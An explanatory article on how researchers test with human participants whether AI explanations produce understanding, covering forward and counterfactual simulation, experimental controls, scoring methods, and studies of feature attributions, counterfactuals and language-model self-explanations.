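# Testing with people whether AI explanations produce understanding

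## What it means to test people's understanding of an AI model

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that develops methods for showing people why a model gave a particular output. Most of these models are ones nobody can read directly, such as neural networks with millions of learned numbers. The people may be doctors, loan officers, software developers, or applicants whom a machine has turned down. In this field, an explanation is anything researchers show a person to convey the reasons for an output, such as a chart, a rule, or a paragraph of text. Researchers need studies with human participants to find out whether the person then understands the model.

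A bank might use a model to screen loan applications. An applicant asks for $20,000 over three years, and the model rejects the application. The bank's software draws a bar chart to explain why. The size of the loan has the longest bar against approval, existing debts have a shorter one, and nine years in the same job count slightly in favour. A loan officer looks at the chart and says it makes sense. Does she now understand the model?

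Her nod at the chart explaining a loan decision doesn't show whether she understands the model. A researcher could ask her whether the model would approve the same person for $15,000, show her ten new applications and ask which ones the model will refuse, or ask her to describe in plain words how the model treats debt. She might pass one of these tests and fail the others. The chart may not contain the answer to the $15,000 question. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) reports simulated credit decisions on real data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. SHAP, a popular method for scoring each input's contribution, ranked the loan amount as the most important factor in all four refusals shown, but an applicant still could not learn from the scores what would have to change to get the credit.

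### Kinds of explanation

The bar chart is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known feature attribution methods. For images, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. Rules give the conditions under which the model produces a certain output, such as refusing an application if debts exceed 40% of income. Explanations by similar examples show earlier applications like this one and the model's decision on each.

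A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, it might tell a rejected loan applicant that they would have got the loan if they had asked for $14,000. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) also applies the idea to approved applicants, telling them how much their figures could worsen before the model would reject them. A self-explanation is a language model's written account of its own answer, given either as step-by-step reasoning or as a justification afterwards.

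Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed hundreds of papers on explanation methods and found that most methods explained single predictions, not the model as a whole, and that feature scores were the most common format. With such an explanation, the officer has seen the reasons for one refusal, so a researcher who asks her about ten new applicants is asking her to generalise from that case.

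### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) sorted ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and much of the later literature uses its terms.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the task it is meant to support. For example, doctors use it to diagnose patients, or loan officers use it to decide applications, and the researcher counts how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task.

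Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people instead of experts, and a proxy task, a simplified version of the real job meant to keep its essence. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or see an input and its output and say what must change to get a desired output (counterfactual simulation). In another form of counterfactual simulation, the researcher changes the input and the participant predicts the new output. Lay participants are cheaper and more plentiful than experts such as loan officers, and the researcher can control the task tightly.

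Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program scores the explanation, for example by how few features it mentions, or by how much the model's output changes after the program deletes the features the explanation ranked highest.

The third level depends on the other two. Doshi-Velez and Kim think computed scores are most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model or explanation. For example, a method that produces shorter explanations is an improvement only if somebody has shown that shorter ones help. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that researchers usually skip this step and optimise the scores without checking whether they track performance on any real task.

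Saving money is one argument for computed scores, and bias in user studies is another. Nauta and colleagues collect arguments that these studies favour simple explanations that match what people already expected over methods that reflect the model more accurately. Suppose the bank's model really did refuse people because they applied on a Tuesday. A truthful chart would look broken, and participants would probably prefer a false one that gave debt as the reason. This is a good objection to asking people which explanation they like, but a much weaker one to asking them to predict the model's decisions, because the truthful chart would help them more.

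### Five things that studies run together

Keep the loan officer, and change one thing at a time.

Explanation correctness, which researchers also call faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. It can drop without changing a person's understanding of the model. Suppose a bug in the bank's software makes it draw the chart's bars in the wrong order. The chart is now less correct, but if the officer never used it and learned how the model behaves from past cases, she can predict its decisions as well as before.

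If she then spends an afternoon with two hundred old decisions, her predictions may improve a good deal. That is a gain in demonstrated understanding, meaning performance on a task with right and wrong answers. Her perceived understanding, which is how well she would say she understands on a rating scale, may not change. Conversely, adding a fluent sentence to the chart that only restates the longest bar may lead her to rate her understanding higher, though it gives her nothing new to predict from.

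Trust is also different from understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of user studies, describes trust as a mix of confidence in the model's accuracy, personal comfort with it and willingness to let it decide. If the officer reads that a rival bank's model discriminated against women, she may trust her own bank's model less, even though her knowledge of how it works hasn't changed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to the opposite case, in which an explanation increases a user's trust without improving their understanding.

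Reliance is how a person acts on a model's output. If a bank requires a loan officer to justify in writing every decision to overrule the model, she will overrule it less often. Some of the refusals she now lets through will be wrong, which makes this overreliance. She relies on the model more because she wants to avoid the paperwork, although she trusts it no more than before.

Published studies do not always keep these measures separate. Rong and colleagues found that researchers measured trust both with questionnaires and by how often people agreed with the model, though agreement is a measure of reliance. Preference can also be mistaken for understanding. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read about loan applicants and compared two pieces of feedback. One added a reason, saying that the bank would have accepted the loan even over 55 months, *because* the amount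 was small. Participants were asked which feedback would be most useful to the customer. That is worth knowing, but they did not have to show that they could predict the bank's decision on the next application.

People also mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. Nauta and colleagues note that when an explanation looks unreasonable, the model or the explanation method may be at fault, and people cannot tell which by inspection alone. Even a correct explanation can be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that is perfectly faithful to the model but would require the person to change their age.

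### Understanding as a set of abilities

This still leaves open what understanding is. Philosophers have no agreed definition, and some of their accounts concern mental states that no experiment observes directly. To avoid this problem, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose describing understanding by what a person can do, and they distinguish six clusters of abilities. Their running example is a hiring system, but it carries over easily to loans.

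- **Recognising** is grasping what a piece of information stands for. The officer has to see that a bar to the left counts against the applicant. This is less trivial than it sounds, since many lay people cannot read a saliency map or a correlation matrix without help.
- **Assessing** is judging when something about the system is inadequate, such as a refusal that rests on a factor the bank has no business using.
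- **Predicting** is anticipating what the model will do with a given input.
- **Intervening** runs the other way, from a wanted outcome back to the changes that would produce it. An applicant lowers the amount; a developer alters the model itself.
- **Explaining** is giving the causes of an output, or an account of how the parts of the system work together.
- **Designing** is being able to specify a system that meets the requirements, part by part. Training a neural network doesn't count, because the person who trains it never specifies how it works.

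Speith and colleagues draw these abilities as a pyramid with designing at the top, but the order isn't strict. Someone who knows the software and nothing about lending might explain a loan refusal well but be unable to judge whether it was appropriate.

Which ability matters depends on who is asking. A rejected applicant who wants to succeed next time needs to be able to intervene. An auditor checking for discrimination needs to assess the model's past decisions and predict whether future ones will follow the same pattern. A study that measures only prediction therefore tests what only some people need. Measuring prediction also can't replace measuring the other abilities. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated AI, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Baer and colleagues count successful prediction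 as evidence of understanding, but they don't assume that any one ability fully captures it.

One objection is that a person could have the abilities and still not understand. They might parrot an explanation or guess a model's output, and guessing correctly is easier when a loan model has only two possible outputs. Speith and colleagues answer that parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor lucky guessing as predicting, and that a careful researcher can catch both by asking for a reworded explanation or for predictions across a range of altered cases. Similarly, they rule out self-reports because researchers can't tell from a rating whether a person has the ability or only feels that they understand.

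*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) takes the worry further, arguing that being able to replicate a process does not necessarily imply understanding it. It draws a comparison with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Similarly, a clerk with the loan model's complete arithmetic on paper could reproduce every decision without knowing why debt matters, and more test cases wouldn't reveal this because the clerk would get them all right. Speith and colleagues concede that on a demanding philosophical account, abilities are only fallible signs of understanding, and that someone may understand but lack the words to show it. They defend their approach on the practical grounds that the field needs something it can measure.

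It seems right to describe understanding in terms of abilities, but this works less well as a strict definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) formalizes the account so that a person understands a model if and only if they have one or more of the abilities. Taken literally, this condition implies that a loan applicant who can read the word "refused" understands the loan model. The account is more useful for requiring researchers to name the ability they tested than for defining understanding.

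Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, separates comprehension ("knowing that") from enabledness ("knowing how"), each of which can range from shallow to deep. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tests understanding with a mix of factual, prediction and open-ended questions. It also warns that multiple-choice answers can overstate understanding, because people may recognise or guess an answer they could not have produced themselves.

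### How often researchers test with people

Papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations with people, though the exact share depends heavily on what one counts. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing, and 128 of those had tested with people, which is 0.7% of the total. That figure is best read as a minimum, because the search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but left out the word "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%.

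Counts from leading conferences are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. About 11% reported a user study, while 56% reported testing faithfulness. These percentages are approximate, since the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. In smaller samples from 2025, 19% of papers at a computer-vision conference and 20% at a language-processing conference reported a user study. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced new methods and found user studies in 22%, a share that stayed roughly flat as the field grew. Fewer than a quarter of those studies used domain experts, so only about one new method in twenty was tested with the people it was meant for. In a third of the papers, the only evidence was examples that looked convincing.

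A user study doesn't necessarily test understanding. In many of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, researchers asked questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", and 13 of the papers did not report how many people took part. Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 papers with user studies, published over five years at nine leading venues. They classified 22 as measuring subjective understanding and 25 as measuring objective understanding. Only nine measured both, which a study must do to show whether the people who feel they understand a model actually do.

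## Predicting what a model will output

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. This is the most direct test of demonstrated understanding, because the researcher can mark the loan officer's answers right or wrong without asking how she feels about the chart.

Researchers use the name "forward simulation" for two different tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed showing people the input together with an explanation, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines forward simulation that way. But many explanations reveal the output. For example, LIME explanations come with a predicted probability, and someone who reads that the chance of refusal is 93% can predict a refusal without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore took the explanations away before the test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Later researchers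 have both borrowed from their design and criticized it.

### The test, phase by phase

In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, participants predicted the outputs of neural networks that sorted items into two classes. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used people's records to classify them by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

1. Participants study 16 examples. For each one they see the input, the true label and the model's prediction, but no explanation.
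2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have. They may not look back at the examples.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without looking back.

The result is the simulation gain:

simulation gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

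In this design, "with explanations" means after studying them. A participant who gets 20 of 32 inputs right in the first round and 24 in the second improves from 62.5% to 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, calculate the gain the same way and point out that it can be near zero because people who already predict well have little room to improve. A negative gain suggests that the explanations misled people.

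By the second round, participants have seen the explanations, but they have also read the examples twice and attempted every question once. Hase and Bansal therefore go too far when they say that any improvement is attributable only to the explanations because nothing else has changed. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They also object to showing participants the true labels, which don't help people learn what the model does and may bias their answers.

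An alternative is to give each participant only one condition. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and had them learn to predict image classifiers, some with heatmaps and some without. Another group saw placebo heatmaps, computed from the image alone, in case having something extra to look at made people try harder. It didn't seem to, since the placebo group did slightly worse than the group with no heatmaps at predicting a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. After five training examples on the same task, people with no explanation correctly predicted 55.7% of the model's outputs, and people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 77.6%. Some methods also helped with a model that classified leaves, but none helped with a model that often confused two species of fox.

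Using a separate group for each condition removes the practice effect but adds noise, because it compares different people, who vary in how good they are at this sort of puzzle. Colin and colleagues needed about 30 people per condition.

### Four controls

Hase and Bansal's study was the first to combine four controls, each of which rules out one way an explanation could look useful when it isn't.

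Researchers must test people on different items from the ones they saw explained. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that explained and tested the same items, so participants could get the answer from the explanation. Colin and colleagues point out that in such a test, an explanation containing only the model's output would earn a perfect score. Using different items means participants have to remember what they learned, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants complained about this. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training examples during the test so that they didn't have to rely on memory.

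The study also needs a baseline in which people see the same examples without explanations, because people learn from examples alone, sometimes quickly. In Colin and colleagues' leaf task, participants who never saw an explanation went from 70.1% correct after the first five examples to 78.6% after fifteen. Without a baseline, a researcher who saw people correctly predict nearly four in five outputs might well credit the heatmap explanations.

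One control is to balance the test items by whether the model was right. Suppose a model is 85% accurate and a participant knows the true label of every item, which is plausible when the task is to judge whether a film review is positive. If she ignores the model and always gives the true label, she will predict about 85% of its outputs correctly on items drawn at random. If half the test items are ones the model got right and half are ones it got wrong, the same strategy scores 50%, which is no better than guessing.

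Without balancing, real learning can barely change the score. Imagine a second participant who correctly predicts the model's output on 90% of the items the model gets right and 60% of the items it gets wrong. She scores 85.5% on the random sample, half a point more than the participant who ignored the model. On the balanced set, she scores 75% and the other participant scores 50%.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the items by the model's output, so that answering "positive" every time would also score 50%. As a related precaution, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, separately measured how often participants chose the class the model had predicted and how often they chose the correct bird.

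Balancing the test set distorts the model's error rate. The model is wrong on half the examples, and Hase and Bansal made sure participants knew this. Participants therefore get no credit for knowing that an 85% accurate model is usually right, although that knowledge is useful. A score of 75% on a balanced set is good evidence that a person has learned about the model, but it doesn't estimate how often they would predict the model correctly at work.

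The remaining control is to require participants to answer every item. Some explanations are rules that apply to very few inputs. If a rule covers 10 inputs in 100, participants who may skip the rest can score 100% on the ten they answer, but they will average about 55% if they must guess at the other 90. In slides for a talk on the study, Hase and Bansal also allow a softer version, in which participants may abstain but lose marks for it.

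### What Hase and Bansal found

The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, trained them in person and screened them for understanding of the task. Two failed the screening and one finished suspiciously fast, which left 29. Ten of these returned for a second test with a different dataset and a different kind of explanation. The students gave 2,166 responses, about half in forward simulation. The rest were in counterfactual simulation, in the form where the researcher alters the input and the student predicts the new output.

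Each test used one of five methods:

- LIME fits a simple linear model around the input and lists the five most important features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule that holds with high probability, for example that reviews like this one containing a certain word come out positive.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known case and the features that matter to the resemblance. It is itself a neural network that classifies by similarity, so its explanations describe that network and not the one the other methods explain.
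- The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- The composite combines all of the above.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for text and tabular data combine both kinds of test, and the columns for the two tests combine both kinds of data, so every response counts once in each pair of columns.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
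|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two figures in bold differ clearly from zero. LIME raised people's accuracy on tabular data from 70.74% to 81.99% (p = .014), and the prototype method raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation from 63.13% to 72.66% (p = .032). Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input, as they can in the counterfactual test.

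No method clearly improved forward simulation, and three of the five estimates in that column are negative. Hase and Bansal write that LIME improves both kinds of simulation on tabular data, but the 11.25-point gain is an average over the two tests, so it doesn't establish a gain in forward simulation alone.

Even the two clear results are weaker evidence than they seem. The table contains twenty comparisons, so about one would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of p = .05 even if no explanation had any effect. Two fell below it, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for even ten comparisons, which lowers the threshold to .005.

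The results also don't show that the other methods fail. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on text runs from about −8.6 to +10.6 points, so LIME could be harmful, useless or nearly as good there as it was on tabular data. Many of the study's intervals extend roughly 9.5 points either side of the estimate. With that much noise, a study has less than a one in five chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, and only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a gain of 10. Only large estimates can be clearly different from zero under these conditions, so the estimates that meet that standard are likely to be too high.

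The more than two thousand responses came from only thirty-nine tests, about four for each of the ten combinations of method and dataset. One quick student in the LIME group could shift the result by several points, and asking that student another thirty questions wouldn't fix it. Hase and Bansal allowed for this grouping in their statistics, which is partly why the intervals are so wide, and they ask readers to treat the results with caution.

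Individual items suggest why explanations fail. One review called a film "bittersweet", and the model judged it positive. Anchor's explanation was that single word. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. A rule about reviews that contain "bittersweet" doesn't apply to a review without the word, so it couldn't help participants predict the model's output. Seven of 13 responses were correct, and no method improved accuracy. Results were better for a review that said a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two. LIME had marked "funny" and "moment" as the words in the film's favour, and both remained in the altered review. With LIME or prototype explanations, correct responses rose from three of six to five of six.

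The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". Their ratings did not predict their accuracy. On text, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, and the range was almost the same on tabular data. For example, students gave the composite method an average rating of 5.10 on tabular data, second only to LIME, but it improved their accuracy by a third of a percentage point. Hase and Bansal note that they haven't shown there is no relationship. But a relationship too weak to find in over a thousand rated predictions gives researchers little reason to replace the test with a questionnaire.

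### How the scoring changes the result

Marking predictions right or wrong works well enough when a model has two possible outputs, but badly when it has many. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people watch an AI agent play a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, where four in a row wins. Participants predicted the agent's next move four times, and 10, 3, 3 and 80 of them got it right. Because almost everyone failed or almost everyone succeeded each time, these scores could not be used to tell whether the explanations had helped.

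Yet many of the wrong answers were close. On the second occasion, 53 people chose the same wrong square, which the agent ranked among its best four. Right-or-wrong scoring gives them zero, the same as someone who chose a very poor square.

Koujalgi and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent's own evaluations set the partial credit. For every square, the agent estimates its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The measure they call Loss in Value is then

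loss = value of the square the agent chose − value of the square the person predicted

A prediction has zero loss if it names the square the agent chose or one the agent rated equally highly. On the first occasion, the agent rated its best square 0.2118 and the runner-up 0.2009, so predicting the runner-up gave a loss of 0.0109. On the second, predicting the runner-up gave a loss of 0.0427, about four times as large, because the gap between the agent's top two ratings was much wider.

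Right-or-wrong scoring had shown no significant differences between the groups given different explanations. The new measures showed one, using a simpler variant that counts how many places down the agent's ranking the prediction fell. When Koujalgi and colleagues rescored an older study of 124 people predicting an agent with only four options, they found no significant differences. They say it's unclear whether their methods are good enough.

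Hamid, Dodge and colleagues are more enthusiastic about the measure in *Loss in Value*. They used it with 69 people who watched the same kind of game and each made 17 predictions. Thirty-four saw the original explanations and 35 saw a revised set. In plots of the scores, the two groups differed visibly on one prediction with right-or-wrong marking and on six with Loss in Value.

From those six predictions, the researchers found a problem with the revised explanations, which listed the agent's top five options for the move it had just made. People used the list to guess the agent's next move. This worked when the game continued along the same lines, but when the opponent's reply changed the situation, people still followed the outdated list. The list helped on three of the six predictions and hurt on the other three, which an overall average would hide.

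The comparison between the two scoring methods is less convincing, since Hamid and colleagues judged it by looking at box plots. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024), a fuller report of the same study, gives the raw counts for one of the six, the ninth move of the first game. Twenty of the 34 people with the original explanations (59%) predicted it correctly, against 8 of the 35 with the revised ones (23%), a difference that is clear without a new measure.

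Loss in Value also gives people partial credit for knowing the game, which balancing was meant to prevent. Someone who plays well but ignores the agent will tend to pick strong squares. If the agent also plays well, it will value those squares highly, and the person's losses will be small. A researcher could guard against this by including moves where the agent misjudges the position, a precaution that right-or-wrong scoring also needs. The measure also requires a model that assigns a value or probability to every option, and many systems reveal only their final answer.

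### What experts do with the test

Experts already have their own ways of predicting, while students and online volunteers usually know little about the task beyond what the researcher tells them. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, tested forward simulation with 14 control-room operators, eight from mining and six from a paper-pulp plant. The model forecast a key measurement in the industrial process, and a dashboard showed which sensors had influenced the forecast. The researchers covered the forecast with a piece of paper, left the explanations in view, and asked the operators to point to where they thought the hidden line would go.

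Most of the operators didn't use the explanations. By the paper's count, two of seven in one process and two of six in the other relied on them, though that count covers only 13 of the 14. The rest checked the sensors they check every day and predicted what the process would do, rather than what the model would forecast. That was sensible, because predicting the process is their job, and with the forecast hidden they were in much the same position as on any other shift.

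The operators are the real-life counterpart of the participant who knows all the true labels. If the model forecasts well, an operator who also forecasts well will match it and appear to understand it. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones. This is difficult in a factory because someone has to find enough cases where the model was wrong and an experienced operator would have been right.

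The test was a poor measure of whether the mining operators understood the model, but it did reveal that the dashboard didn't suit its intended users. All eight operators had trouble finding the information they wanted, and follow-up questions showed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally rely on.

### Is prediction the same as understanding?

Colin and colleagues come close to equating understanding a model with predicting its output. They say people understand the rules a model uses if they can apply those rules to predict its output correctly. This could be wrong because a person might predict the output without understanding the rules, or understand the rules without being able to predict the output.

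Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with more than three outstanding debts and uses no other information, and that nearly all of the bank's heavily indebted customers apply through brokers while everyone else applies at a branch. A loan officer studies two hundred past decisions, concludes that the model refuses applications from brokers, and predicts 95 of the next 100 decisions correctly. She is still wrong about how the model works. If the bank asked her why the model had refused a customer, she would give the wrong reason, even though she had a lot of evidence for it.

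None of the four controls would detect this. Her test items are new, she has a baseline, she answers every question, and balancing by the model's correctness doesn't separate the effect of debts from that of brokers. Including a customer with no debts who applies through a broker would reveal the problem. But a researcher would have to suspect the real rule to think of including that customer, and nobody fully knows the real rule of a large neural network. A simpler check is to ask her what information she thinks the model uses. Baer and colleagues, for example, ended their forward simulation study with a survey that included open-ended questions.

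So predicting correctly isn't sufficient for understanding, at least when the test uses whatever items the researcher happens to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the things we understand as structured and interconnected, and says that we typically understand even a single event by connecting it with others. The officer has found a connection that holds among the bank's current customers, but it doesn't produce the refusals. If the brokers start sending customers without debts, her predictions will fail.

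Someone can also understand a model well and still predict its outputs badly. A developer at the bank, for example, has built a model that multiplies forty figures by forty weights, adds up the results and approves anyone who scores above a cut-off. She understands it better than anyone else in the building. She chose the figures, knows which ones matter and why, and can explain any refusal in detail once she has the calculation in front of her. A researcher asks her to predict the model's decisions on twenty applicants who all score very close to the cut-off. She can't add forty products in her head, so she gets ten right, which is what someone who knew nothing about the model could expect to get by guessing.

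One might reply that the developer can't predict those cases without a calculator but can still say at once whether another debt would raise or lower an applicant's score. The philosopher Henk de Regt, as summarised in Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, counts the ability to make qualitative predictions from a theory without doing the calculation as part of scientific understanding. Walters (2025), in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, likewise proposes a link between understanding and prediction. This reply seems right, since it's hard to imagine somebody who understands a model but can't anticipate anything about it. But it only makes *some* ability to predict necessary for understanding, which is much weaker than making it necessary to pass a particular test. Scoring matters too, since a measure like Loss in Value would barely penalise the developer for her ten mistakes.

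Explanations of single outputs create a less obvious version of the same gap. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that understanding why a model made one prediction may be a different kind of understanding from grasping the model as a whole. If so, testing an applicant with forward simulation on new cases could fail to detect that she fully understands why the bank refused her.

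Hamid and colleagues' game study offers some evidence that people can get better at describing an agent's behavior without getting better at predicting it. Participants predicted the agent's moves and also described in their own words how it behaved, and the researchers scored the descriptions for correct and incorrect ideas. People with the revised explanations scored higher, 129 against 109 on average, and were more likely to notice, for example, that the agent ignored its opponent's moves. Their predictions were, if anything, slightly worse. Hamid and colleagues connect this with the difference between knowing facts about something and knowing how to do it, which usually takes practice.

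The evidence for both changes is weak, though. The improvement in the descriptions was significant (p = .049) only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which assumes that the revised explanations could not make the descriptions worse. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10, close to the .089 for the decline in prediction.

Hamid and colleagues also conclude, independently of those numbers, that researchers should test prediction only when the explanation is meant to support it. Someone thinking of buying a self-driving car may need to predict whether it will brake when a pedestrian steps into the road, but may not care which route it takes into town.

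## Predicting the effect of a changed input

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a person knows how a change to an input, such as adding a debt to a loan application, would affect a model's output. The person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output after the researcher alters the input.

A counterfactual explanation also involves a changed input, but it includes the model's decision on that input. For example, an applicant refused $20,000 over three years might read in the bank's software that the model would have approved $14,000. In counterfactual simulation, a researcher shows the loan officer the same refusal and asks her to predict whether the model would approve the same person for $15,000.

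A researcher can use the test to evaluate the explanation. If a loan officer has read that the model would have approved a loan of $14,000, asking her about that amount would only test whether she was paying attention. She can infer that the model would also have approved $12,000. She has to guess about $15,000, unless she knows that $14,000 was the most the model would have approved, and she has learned nothing about $20,000 over five years.

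Counterfactual simulation has a practical advantage over forward simulation because people can usually keep reading the explanation while they predict. An explanation of the original output doesn't normally reveal the output for the altered input. Hase and Bansal's students, for example, could keep reading the prototypes that helped them. But the task is also harder. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which people were slower and less accurate at saying whether a changed input would change a system's recommendation than at predicting the original recommendation.

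### What people learn from counterfactual explanations

Computer scientists have proposed over 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations, mostly without testing whether they help people. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers, 21% of which included any user testing. In their own experiment, they gave 127 people a fictional app called SafeLimit, which predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app based its predictions on the person's weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and stomach fullness.

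Participants first predicted the app's verdict in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group saw only the verdict. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, which is a forward simulation task even though some of the earlier explanations were counterfactual.

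Across both phases, people predicted correctly 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group, which got neither. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically clear, and it was fewer than four extra correct answers in eighty. People found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted the app more with them, although they predicted about equally well with either.

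Practice improved people's predictions about sex and stomach fullness, but not about weight, units or drinking time. Warren and colleagues can't attribute this improvement to the explanations, because it didn't depend on which group people were in. Knowing that John would have been fine with 3 units doesn't tell you how much a heavier man could drink over a longer evening. This difficulty still matters for loan explanations, which mostly concern quantities such as amounts, incomes and debts.

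People also already know a good deal about alcohol before they use a drink-driving app. To measure how much this matters, Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, built a second app, ChemSafe, which judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. The cases and their logic were the same as SafeLimit's, but units of alcohol became pH, and stomach fullness became a PNEC rating. In the first experiment, 177 people studied 16 cases with explanations and then predicted 16 new ones. They got 66% right for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. So most of what they seemed to have learned about SafeLimit was probably prior knowledge about drinking. Participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but again predicted no better with them. The experiment had no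 group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped.

In another experiment, Celar and Byrne reversed all the apps' decisions. SafeLimit now cleared people who were over the limit and failed people who were under it. Its explanations were reversed too, such as that drinking fewer units would put someone over the limit. Participants who learned the pattern from the sixteen examples should have scored above 50% on the new cases. The 184 participants scored 42% for alcohol and 52% for chemicals, and they were more confident about alcohol. They seem to have predicted what a working app would decide, much as the control-room operators in Brorsson and colleagues' study predicted the industrial process instead of the model.

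Counterfactual explanations did better when Celar and Byrne asked 173 people to imagine that the details were their own and decide whether to drive or, with ChemSafe, to handle the chemical. People's decisions agreed with the app more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones when the outcome was good, such as being under the limit, but less often when it was bad. In both cases, the more helpful explanation was the one that mentioned the bad outcome, so people may have been responding to the warning more than to the counterfactual form.

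### Language models that explain themselves

Researchers have also used the test to find out whether a language model's self-explanations help people predict what it will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, 2023) were the first to apply counterfactual simulation to free-form self-explanations. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, leading models at the time.

When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that pork is uncommon in Morocco for religious reasons. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled people about how GPT-4 would answer. A false explanation can also help people predict a model's answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, the explanation is false,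 but it is a good guide to a model that also answers that penguins can fly.

Chen and colleagues gave each explanation two scores. A language model wrote several altered questions related to the explanation, and people judged which of them the explanation implied an answer to. Then

precision = altered questions where the model gives the implied answer ÷ altered questions with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of altered questions with an implied answer

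Suppose an explanation implies an answer to six of ten altered questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six. Its precision is 5/6, or 83%. Its generality depends on how varied the six questions are, which a program can estimate from the words they share. The explanation "humans don't eat meat" is more general than "Muslims don't eat pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

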